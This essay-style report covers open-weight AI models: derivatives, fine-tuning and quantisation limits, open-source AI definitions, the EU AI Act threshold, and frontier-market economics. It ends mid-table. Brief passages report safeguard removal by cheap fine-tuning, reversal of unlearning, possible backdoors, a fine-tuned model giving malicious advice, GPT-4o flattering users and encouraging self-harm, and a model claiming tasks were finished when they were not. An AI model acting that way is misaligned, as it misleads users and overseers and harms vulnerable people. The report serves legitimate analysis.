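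Model editing aims to change a single fact that a model has learned. A researcher looks for the weights that matter most when the model recalls, say, who runs a company, and calculates a small change to them that makes the model give a different name. The edited model may still draw conclusions from the old fact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially modify once a model has learned it.

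### What people do with released models

Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site. More than 113,000 were derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. These totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative, but they show that people reuse released weights on a large scale.

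*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the site's records to draw family trees among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned models and 13 were quantised copies, which store the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations. Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

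Many derivatives are repackaged copies whose makers did not intend to change how the model behaves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. A compressed copy is useful to someone with a small computer, much as a compiled program is useful to someone without a compiler, but it is weak evidence that outsiders can change a model the way programmers change software.

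People still make many real changes to released models. Uploads of new fine-tuned models peaked at nearly 6,000 a month in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. By that September, 63% of new fine-tuned models had a Chinese base model. But few of them find many users. Longpre and colleagues left out more than a million of the site's 1.88 million models because each had fewer than 200 downloads.

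Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions of models from one generation to the next. The recorded task, such as translating text or classifying images, differed in 23% of cases. Fine-tuned models usually listed fewer languages than their base models, and often only English. Their documentation was about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Two models fine-tuned from the same base had descriptions more similar to each other's than to the base model's, which suggests that different people make similar kinds of change.

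Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 recorded cases, usually towards more permissive terms. For instance, Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. It was most often replaced with the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which don't restrict use. Some of these changes may break the original terms. Software forks can violate licences too, but people who modify models often seem not to know or care what the licence requires.

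These records have gaps. Laufer and colleagues could trace only the relationships that uploaders had recorded, and descriptions may not match what a model does. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found a task label on only 49.2% of the models it examined. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports 3.02 million parent–child links among 1.86 million models. Merged models have more than one parent, but they are rare, so some of the links are probably duplicates, and the number of links is a poor guide to the number of derived models.

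### Repairing one fault

A programmer can often fix one fault without affecting anything else. Doing the same in a model can take a lot of care, as Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) show in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*. Their company, Abacus.AI, wanted to improve Nemotron-3.5, an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. The model reasoned well through long programming tasks but sometimes failed because of a few small missteps, such as repeating an action that had already failed or saying it had finished when it hadn't. The team kept the correction small, and versions that had moved further from the original solved fewer test tasks.

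But merging a very small correction into the weights can erase it. Nvidia's standard release stores the weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which leaves gaps between the numbers it can represent. The next number above 0.5, for example, is about 0.5039, so adding less than about 0.002 to a weight of 0.5 has no effect. The team's median correction was 1.5% of a gap, or about 0.00006 for this weight, so rounding would return the weight to 0.5 after the merge.

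Only 2.6% of the weights in the adapted parts of the model received a correction of at least half a gap. Measured by overall size, about two thirds of the correction disappeared. Whether a weight moved depended on the size of the gap around it, not on how much that weight mattered, so what survived was not just a weaker version of the original correction.

Nvidia also publishes a compressed release of the same model that is cheaper to run and stores many of its weights in 8 or 4 bits. When the team merged the same correction into this release, 93% of it disappeared, and the 4-bit weights did not change.

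Sandha and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding the merged weights at every training step. The training program could then measure the errors of the rounded model that users would run, and adjust the correction so that it still worked after rounding. The standard release's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. In the team's tests, the model kept its other abilities, including reasoning and following instructions. Ordinary LoRA training with the same data lost most of its gain after merging.

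*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports a similar loss in other models. Merging an adapter into Nvidia's 4-bit format with one common rounding method left the models only 0.3 to 7.1 percentage points better on six classification tests than they were without fine-tuning. In a different 4-bit format, simple rounding lost at most 3.6 points. A user can avoid the problem by keeping the adapter in a separate file, but the model then needs more computation each time it runs.

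Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Sandha and colleagues show that a careful team can limit side effects, but their tests can find only the side effects that somebody thought to look for.

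Programmers can also check a change by comparing two versions of the source code line by line. Anyone with the weights of two models can calculate the exact difference between them, but the result is a list of numbers that nobody can read. Goel and colleagues tried to turn such differences into words. They first put 20 ordinary questions to each altered version of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, and had another model guess the version's hidden topic from its answers. The guesses averaged 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

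The team then trained an adapter on 4,660 altered models whose topics it knew. With this adapter, a newly altered model could name the topic it had learned, and its answers averaged 4.8. A separate adapter, trained to name the secret codes, identified none of them in 100 tests on each of five models. An adapter trained on hidden topics was also nearly useless for news events. The method is promising for known kinds of change, but it is still far from letting a user inspect an unfamiliar model the way a programmer inspects a fork.

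### What further training leaves in place

Fine-tuning cannot make some changes to a model, however carefully it is done. Suppose a developer finds that the pretraining text included private medical records. Fine-tuning can teach the model not to repeat them, but the records have already influenced the weights. Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, but according to the update to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent studies reversed these methods by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. So little training could hardly have taught the models the subject again from nothing, so the methods probably hide much of the knowledge rather than remove it. Most of this research concerns dangerous knowledge, and the results might differ somewhat for medical records. Because modification is cheap, users can also remove a model's safeguards.

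Filtering the text before pretraining seems to work better. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents. Filters have greatly reduced what models know about some technical subjects, but one attempt had little effect, and they work less well against simple behaviour such as offensive language.

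In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) recommend that if some of an existing model's training data breaks an organisation's privacy or licensing rules, the organisation should remove that data and train a new model. They acknowledge that the new model may not be as good. Only someone with the original data can follow this advice, and for a model the size of Olmo 3 32B it means paying for the whole training run again.

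Changing a model's architecture also usually requires training again from scratch. A LoRA correction has to fit the existing matrices. Developers can add some parts to a finished model, such as new words in its vocabulary, and continue training. But they can't freely redesign how the rest of the model connects and keep the old weights, because those weights only work in the arrangement they were trained in.

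The original mixture of pretraining text is just as hard to alter. A company that wants a model with better Korean can continue pretraining on Korean text, which often makes sense, but this adds Korean to what the model already learned. It doesn't show what the model would have been like if a third of its original text had been Korean, or if its developers had left out social media.

### Keeping a modified model up to date

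A patch for one program often works on its forks too, because they usually still contain the lines it changes. A LoRA correction, however, adjusts particular starting weights, so a group that corrected Alibaba's Qwen2.5 would have to train a new correction for Qwen3, which has different weights. Sandha and colleagues found that a correction may not transfer even to a compressed copy of the same model.

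Remaking a small correction for a new model can be cheap. The group can reuse its script and its training examples, which cost more than the training in Goel and colleagues' news experiment. Repeating a change that costs 2 cents is hardly a burden, and it may take less work than BoringSSL's maintainers put into keeping Google's patches compatible with OpenSSL.

The settings may not carry over, though. When Sandha and colleagues used the same learning rate for every number format in the compressed release, the 4-bit weights had not changed after 105 steps, and the researchers stopped the run. The group also has to test the new version from scratch. If its modification involved reinforcement learning on the scale of Olmo 3's, each new base model could cost it another $250,000.

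Improvements to a derivative are also hard to merge into the original model. The maintainers of Linux can merge a contributor's patch, but Alibaba can't merge the 151,448 derivatives of Qwen into the next version. It can reuse any training examples and ideas that their makers publish, as the developers of Kimi K2 did with the update rule that began in the NanoGPT speedrun. This cooperation is useful, but it's closer to how scientists share results than to how programmers share code.

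A developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version, which was possible because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

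Software has this problem too, since a downloaded copy of OpenSSL stays vulnerable until its owner upgrades. But a Linux distribution such as Debian can build a corrected package for all its users, and their other programs mostly keep working. If OpenAI published a corrected gpt-oss-120b, anyone who had fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights. OpenAI could instead publish the fix as an adapter for owners of derived models to add to their own weights, but as with any merge, they would have to test whether it still worked alongside their changes.

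Many developers of derived models might not bother to fix faults inherited from their base models. Hugging Face says that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. This measures users' attention, not how long developers maintain their models, but it suggests that many derived models will keep those faults.

### Depending on someone else's weights

Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo argued in October 2026 that an organisation that only fine-tunes also depends on other developers to keep releasing base models. They say that providers of closed models can withdraw them. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government restricted their use by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the restrictions. Open weights remove this risk, since an organisation that has downloaded them can keep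 running and fine-tuning them.

An organisation that relies on a model's released weights can't count on getting better ones. The original developer may keep its next model private, adopt a stricter licence or concentrate on abilities the organisation doesn't need. The organisation could continue to train its old weights, but it couldn't rebuild the model with a different data mixture, training objective or architecture without material the developer never released. Lin and colleagues call this the model equivalent of a "dead end".

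They also argue that incomplete information about a model's training is a problem from the start. The organisation can't check whether the developer had the right to use the data, or rule out a backdoor. Further training may remove the unwanted behaviour that the organisation tests for, but other unwanted behaviour could remain. The problem has become more common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

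Few organisations seem to have reached this dead end so far. One whose supplier stops releasing models can switch to another family and remake its corrections, which may cost very little. The supply of open weights has also been growing. Hugging Face reports that the Chinese company Baidu published no models on the site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The risk is more serious for an organisation that has spent heavily on further training of one model, or that can't accept models from certain countries, because it has fewer alternatives.

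Lin and colleagues propose "fully open and sovereign" models, for which everything used to make the model, including data and code, must be public and independent of proprietary products. A model fine-tuned from Qwen would not qualify, even if the fine-tuning were fully open, because Alibaba has not released Qwen's pretraining data. Lin and colleagues ask only for a functional reproduction, not identical weights.

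To show that this is practical, Lin and colleagues built a reranker, a model that scores search results by how well they match a query. Developers usually make rerankers by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Lin and colleagues instead pretrained their own model on a public collection of text and fine-tuned it on public examples, using only a handful of GPUs for most of the experiments. They report that it is competitive with rerankers built on open-weight models.

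A reranker does one narrow job, and Lin and colleagues say they could not realistically compete with large companies on general reasoning or programming. They expect their early search systems to combine their own models with proprietary ones. If the Allen Institute stopped releasing models, an organisation that had built on Olmo 3 32B would have the data and recipe to carry on but would have to pay for every new training run itself.

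## Which parts of a model count as its source

People who share software disagree about whether a release like Qwen's, which leaves out the pretraining data, gives users the freedoms that a free program would. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of a model are its source. The evidence consists of licence texts, policy statements and mailing list arguments, which can't settle the question the way an experiment might. But the arguments often rest on claims about what developers do and what it costs them, which are easier to check.

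### The preferred-form rule

The *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPL), one of the main free-software licences, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Any other form, such as a compiled program, is object code. Anyone who distributes object code must also make the source available.

The rule depends on how people work, not on the type of file. JoeBuck (2011), in *The "preferred form" issue*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, gives the example of an image made in the drawing program Gimp. Its source is the file in Gimp's own format, because the artist would open that file to change the image. Even C code may not count as source if a tool generated it from something else that the programmer edits.

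The source of an ordinary program is usually obvious, because building the program takes so little time and computing that hardly anyone has a reason to edit the compiled file instead. For a model, the answer depends on the change and the budget. Almost anyone who wanted Olmo 3 32B to answer in a different style would start from the weights. Someone who wanted to remove private medical records from it would prefer to start from the data, if they could afford the $2.75 million training run.

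If the same training run cost 6 cents, like a build of Linux, many people who now fine-tune would probably change the data mixture and retrain instead. Some would still fine-tune, since a few hundred examples are easier to prepare than a new version of a 5.5-trillion-token dataset. But people prefer to modify weights partly because it costs less, and the GPL's definition of source code doesn't address whether price should count.

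### What the Open Source Initiative requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The new definition applies the preferred-form rule to machine learning and requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which amounts to a functional reproduction.

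The developer doesn't have to release all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sets out what is due for each kind:

| Kind of training data | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Data that anyone may copy, change and pass on | The data itself |
| Public data that others can inspect while it stays online | Full details of where to get it |
| Data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
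| Data the developer can't share, such as patients' records | A detailed description |

The definition itself requires only a list of the publicly available data, so the duty in the first row comes from the FAQ.

When volunteers tested OSI's definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts or had incompatible legal terms. OSI doesn't treat these results as certifications, but they show that the definition requires much more than downloadable weights. Most popular open-weight models would fail both OSI's test and its critics' stricter ones. OSI and its critics mainly disagree about developers who publish their code and describe all their data but withhold some of the data.

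### The case for leaving some data out

OSI mainly argues that training data matters for studying a model but isn't necessarily what practitioners use to modify one. While OSI was drafting its definition of open source AI, its volunteer groups judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did, though their judgment may differ from what developers do.

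A contributor to OSI's forum argues in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that nobody retrains OLMo or Pythia just to replicate the build before shipping it, the way Debian rebuilds packages, because retraining costs money, doesn't produce an identical model and doesn't earn academic credit. People fine-tune instead, or train from scratch to make something better. The published rebuilds fit this description. The contributor accepts that retraining could make sense for fixing bugs or security problems when working around them would cost more.

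The other main reason is legal. Developers can't always share data they were allowed to train on, and OSI argues that requiring all of it would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also wants open models in fields such as medicine, where a hospital could use a detailed description of the training data to put its own patients' records into the same form. OSI adds that its original definition never required reproducible software builds either. The comparison is fair, since Debian began enforcing reproducibility only in 2026.

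OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in computing, supports the definition, arguing that a model has no human-written form. Information about the data serves in its place, because it helps a user study a model for bias and work out how to remove it.

OpenFold is a partial test of whether a description of the training data can replace the data itself. Its makers worked from DeepMind's written account and matched AlphaFold 2's overall accuracy. But they could start from a public protein database. A developer with only a description of private patient records would have a harder task.

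### The case for requiring the data

Critics reply that model developers change their data all the time. A post in the forum thread *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?* points out that developers filter, deduplicate and normalise their data in several ways, train a model on each version, and compare the results. Critics argue that if developers themselves prefer to work on the data, any definition of the preferred form must include it. In a straw poll reported in the thread, 87% chose data over weights, but only 15 people voted.

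A developer can probably reduce a language model's vocabulary without the data, by deleting the weights for unneeded words and training a little further, although the same post claims that nobody can. Other tasks do need the data, such as finding out what the model would have been like without a particular source.

In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, another thread on the forum, a critic quotes the analyst Stephen O'Grady, who wrote that OSI's draft couldn't guarantee the right to study the full system "or modify it deeply". The critic would accept public data even if nobody may legally republish it. An alternative draft, *OSAID v1RC2 STRAW*, would require a copy of the training data or a pointer to one that users can obtain freely, which rules out data that is sold. This compromise answers part of OSI's legal objection, but not the part about medical records.

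In *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Debian developer Russ Allbery (2025) accepts that weights are sufficient for some modifications but doubts that they are sufficient for all. Allbery also argues that source code must let people audit a program and see how it was made, and weights don't reveal, for example, how people labelled the data. Allbery worries that companies could train a model to praise their own products. With the data, outsiders could at least use automated tools to look for the cause of such a bias and, "at least for smaller machine learning models", could rebuild the model without it.

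That qualification implies that publishing the data of a very large model wouldn't let most people rebuild it. The data would still be useful for auditing, since searching a body of text costs far less than training on it.

Allbery thinks that training a program to recognise cats from other people's photographs is probably fair use. Under the principle, though, the result can't be free software unless the photographers consent, because nobody could otherwise redistribute the labelled photographs under free terms. Allbery would count the model as lacking source even if the original developer had thrown the data away.

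The case of a developer who no longer has the data separates the two sides more clearly than the question of who edits what. If recipients only need to be on an equal footing with the original developer, that developer does not have to provide the data. But if source also exists so that people can inspect what they run, the missing data is a defect regardless of who lost it.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK, object to having a separate definition for AI. Both still objected when the news site FOSS Force interviewed them a year after its release. Brock thinks the existing definition was adequate and that the new one has undermined it. She would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights. Perens says that companies still describe closed products as open and that most AI vendors, Meta above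 all, don't accept OSI's authority. These objections concern the policy and its results, and add little to the argument about what someone needs to modify a model.

### What each body has decided

| Body | Position | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative | Weights, code and information about the data | Version 1.0 in use since October 2024 |
| Free Software Foundation | Software and training data should both be free | Preliminary statement, no final criteria |
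| Debian | A 2025 proposal would have kept models without their original training data or program out of its main archive | Withdrawn before a vote |
| inno3 | Weights are like object code, and a sufficient description can stand in for data that nobody may share | Draft for public comment |

The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced the foundation's preliminary position that October. The foundation publishes the GPL, so its reading of the preferred-form rule carries some weight. It accepts that using a nonfree model may sometimes be just. In those cases, according to a statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the software must be free, and users must receive the model in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both. These requirements are close to OSI's, but the foundation wouldn't call the result free. The foundation's *Machine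 Learning Team* page describes its criteria as unfinished, and its directory of free software rates only the software part of machine-learning programs.

Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) began with a proposal by Mo Zhou in April of that year. Zhou acknowledged that releasing a model is generous because training costs so much, but argued that a model without its original training data or program doesn't meet Debian's guidelines for free software. Under the proposal, Debian could not have shipped such a model in "main", the section of its archive reserved for free software. An appendix noted that some of these models might satisfy OSI's definition. Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May, writing that the community was "underprepared to vote on this" (quoted in *withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025).

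The debate also showed that the problem isn't confined to expensive models. GNU Backgammon uses a small neural network to play. In an earlier message, Stefano Zacchiroli reports that its training program and training data are both apparently available, the program under the GPL and the data without a declared licence. Cost is no obstacle there, and the data probably isn't subject to copyright, but a strict rule would still require someone to settle that question.

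Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), which went to a vote in August, was about whether contributors may use AI in their work for Debian. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits this and leaves Debian's existing policies on software freedom unchanged, so Debian still has no formal ruling on what a model's source is.

*An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French firm inno3, offers a text that copyright holders can attach to individual programs under a licence such as the GPL. The text states their view that a model shipped as part of the program should come with the information needed to retrain or replace it. inno3 revised the draft in June 2026 after comments from the Free Software Foundation and the legal network of its European counterpart. Unlike Allbery, inno3 bases the requirement on what the distributor actually holds and uses, so the distributor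 doesn't have to find data it never had. The note doesn't change the licence, and inno3 accepts that a judge might read the licence differently.

### Weights as a compiled program

Many of the critics rely on a comparison that Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, made years before the current debate. In *Machine learning and copyleft*, Stallman (2016) wrote that the training program is effectively a compiler, the training data is the source code, and the trained model is object code. He therefore considered it unethical to release a model trained on a private version of a dataset. Defenders of OSI's definition also appeal to the GPL. An article published by All Things Open describes the data-information rule as the approach Stallman took in that license, but his 2016 comparison supports the critics.

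Weights resemble compiled programs in several respects. A machine produces both from material that people chose, and both are hard to read and can hide tampering. Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, distinguishes the code that runs a model from the code that built it. Developers of open-weight models usually release only the first.

A compiled program's instructions are exactly defined, but its users still want the source. This weakens an argument, made in a post in the OSI forum thread *Training data access*, that a trained model isn't like binary code because its mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data.

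A better objection is that people can do much more with weights than with a compiled program. In the LWN discussion *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025), a reader called mb mocked the idea that nobody needs the training data, asking why anyone would want source code when they could just use the binary. Another reader, kleptog, replied that a binary can only be run, while the weights contain everything there is about the model. Kleptog overstates what the weights contain, since nobody can read the training recipe from them, but is right that they differ from a binary. One critic on OSI's forum compared modifying weights to editing a compiled file byte by byte, but people routinely teach models new skills by fine-tuning them on examples, which they can't do with a compiled program. Fine-tuning falls short only for deeper changes, such as removing knowledge.

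Training data is also harder to read than most source code. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 30,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining text once. The people who wrote those texts weren't writing them to control a model, so even a complete reading wouldn't show which document caused which behaviour. OpenAI's goblins came largely from a reward in post-training, which is part of the recipe and not the pretraining text, so training data is at most part of the source.

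In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, the Free Software Foundation says that the non-software parts of machine learning have no equivalent of source code. It still holds that training data should be free, because users should be able to retrain from scratch as well as continue training. This seems a sounder basis for the critics' case than comparing weights to a binary, since it depends on what users can do with the data.

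### Rebuilding source code with AI

Compiled programs are also becoming easier to turn back into source code. Hobbyists have long done this for old video games through matching decompilation, which means writing C code that compiles to the same bytes as the original game. An AI coding agent can read a function's machine instructions, write C that might have produced them, and compile it with the original compiler and settings. If the bytes differ, it tries again.

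By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source of commercial games, work that used to take volunteer teams years. In December 2025 Willison described how one such project, for a Nintendo 64 game, sped up enormously after its author adopted Claude Opus 4.5 and a new way of organising the work. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes using Claude Code on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually large functions. With help from two other people, its author has recovered 51% of the game's code by bytes.

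The recovered code isn't the original text, because compiling usually discards the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose. Willison quotes the view that a good match should also look like something a developer of that period would plausibly have written. But a programmer can read, change and build the recovered code, which is what the preferred-form rule is meant to protect.

Nobody has an equivalent of decompilation for recovering a training recipe from a model's weights. Decompilation works because each guess costs almost nothing to check, while checking a guess about Olmo 3 32B's pretraining data would cost $2.75 million. An agent decompiling a game can easily make a thousand guesses, and that many guesses about the pretraining data would cost $2.75 billion.

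Recovering a model's training data from its weights would be difficult even if computing were free. An agent reconstructing a program's source code can match one function before finishing the rest, so it can tell when it is 51% of the way there. In training, one wrong document affects every later step, so if the test is whether the weights match, a nearly perfect guess looks almost as wrong as a poor one. Models can sometimes recite passages they were trained on, but this reveals far less than the full list of documents and their order.

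The comparison with compiled programs therefore fits less well than it did in 2016. Weights are much easier to adjust than a compiled program, but a missing training recipe is now much harder to recover than missing source code. What a developer chooses to publish therefore matters more for models than for programs.

### The European threshold for modifiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must, among other things, document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when these duties pass to someone who modifies another company's model. The rule doesn't depend on which parts of the model count as its source.

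Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. In practice, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

For Olmo 3 32B, pretraining took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the calculation is:

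threshold = 1.06 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is the computation needed to train the whole model on another 1.8 trillion tokens. At the speed the Allen Institute achieved, it would take about 326,000 GPU-hours and cost about $650,000. Counting the later stages of the original training would raise the threshold somewhat.

Fully fine-tuning the model on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.2% of the threshold. Repeating all of Olmo 3's post-training would take about 221,000 GPU-hours, so it would probably also stay below the threshold, especially as reinforcement learning uses GPUs inefficiently. A larger model can be modified with even more computation before reaching the threshold. If Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1 is right, someone could modify R1 using as much computation as the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B and still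 not become its provider.

Training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a larger model, so the Commission chose a relative threshold to avoid treating the same modification differently depending on the model's size. If a modifier does not know how much computation the original took and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. For an undocumented model of Olmo 3 32B's size, the lower figure corresponds to about $62,000 of training at the same speed and price. Someone who modified it could therefore become a provider at about a tenth of what it would cost if the original developer had disclosed its figures.

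The rule applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computation it takes. Outsiders who cross the threshold usually have to document only their changes and the data they added, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model carries systemic risk, they also take on the heavier duties for such models, including assessing risks and notifying the Commission.

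The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training computation, and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Computation is also a poor measure of some important changes. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, so someone could make a model considerably more dangerous while staying far below the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle still treat such a change as significant.

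The Act exempts providers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use it. They don't have to publish the training data or code, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk or licences that forbid or charge for commercial use. A smaller open-weight model under a permissive licence could therefore count as open source for this purpose in Europe while failing OSI's definition and every stricter proposal.

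## Who can build models at the frontier

The European threshold applies to people who modify someone else's model. Building a new model that competes with the best costs far more, and economists have asked how many companies can afford to keep doing it.

### Why high fixed costs favour a few companies

Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, which a company pays once however many customers it has. Answering each customer's requests costs comparatively little. The average cost of supplying one unit of output is

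average cost = F ÷ q + c

where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of units sold, and c is the cost of producing each one.

Suppose that developing a competitive model costs $500 million, that running it costs $2 per million tokens, and that customers want 500 trillion tokens in total. If several companies develop equally good models and share the market evenly, their costs are:

| Companies | Tokens each | Fixed cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens |
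|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 trillion | $1 | $3 |
| 2 | 250 trillion | $2 | $4 |
| 10 | 50 trillion | $10 | $12 |

A company that served the whole market could make a profit at $3.50, while a company with half the market would lose money at that price. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

Price competition can drive companies out sooner. If two companies have interchangeable models, each will cut its prices to win the other's customers, until they charge little more than $2 and can't recover the $500 million. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the market was close to this point. On a public ranking in which users choose between two models' answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked model. Many observers believed prices barely covered the cost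 of running the models.

Software also has high fixed costs, but an open-source licence removes most of them for a newcomer. With a fully open recipe for training a model, a newcomer avoids only the development cost and still has to pay for a training run for each new version.

Korinek and Vipra conclude that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Suppose customers pay $50 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each company $10 billion a year. The market can then support five companies. If that cost triples while the $50 billion doubles, the market can support only three. If the market grows faster than the cost, the number rises. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will happen.

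AI companies have been compared with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years before one or a few came to dominate each market. Some of the forces behind that outcome are weaker for AI models. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, but one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. Data from users helps developers improve their models, though it isn't the main source of improvement. But a company with the best model can use it to develop the next one faster than its rivals can. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

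### Entry, falling costs and leaks

Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. One of them was xAI, whose Grok-2 reached third place 17 months after the company was founded. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

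Building models at the frontier takes a large amount of money. xAI, the best-known recent entrant, has $7 billion of hardware in its Colossus supercomputer. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its first Colossus data centre and part of the second to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

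Other start-ups gave up their independence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra believe the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three deals.

A company can reach a given level of capability much more cheaply if it is willing to get there later. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, six months after Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a ninetieth of the figure for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and Grok 4 scored 147.4. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost about $13 million,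 compared with an estimated $490 million for Grok 4. This comparison overstates Moonshot's advantage, because Epoch considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size and labels its estimate of Grok 4's computation speculative. Kimi K2.5 also trailed the best closed models, which were scoring about 154 by January 2026.

Followers save money partly because they know what worked for the leaders. DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, in late 2020. Within about seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of DeepMind's design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used about half as much computation. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs and talk to one another.

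Epoch AI doubts that such leaks can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. A company that learns of an improvement on the day a competitor releases it may still need three months to train a model that uses it. Large companies can copy small ones too, especially if the small ones publish their work. Large companies can also pay more. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai support Epoch's doubt. Both companies used more than three quarters of their research computing on things other than final training runs, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they could have copied the leaders' recipes.

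### The gap in computing power

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The ratio is similar for the research spending figures given earlier, which were $4.1 billion for Anthropic and $357 million for the two Chinese companies combined, although the Chinese figures cover periods that ended a few months earlier.

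Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, in H100 equivalents, how much computing power the five largest developers were using for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
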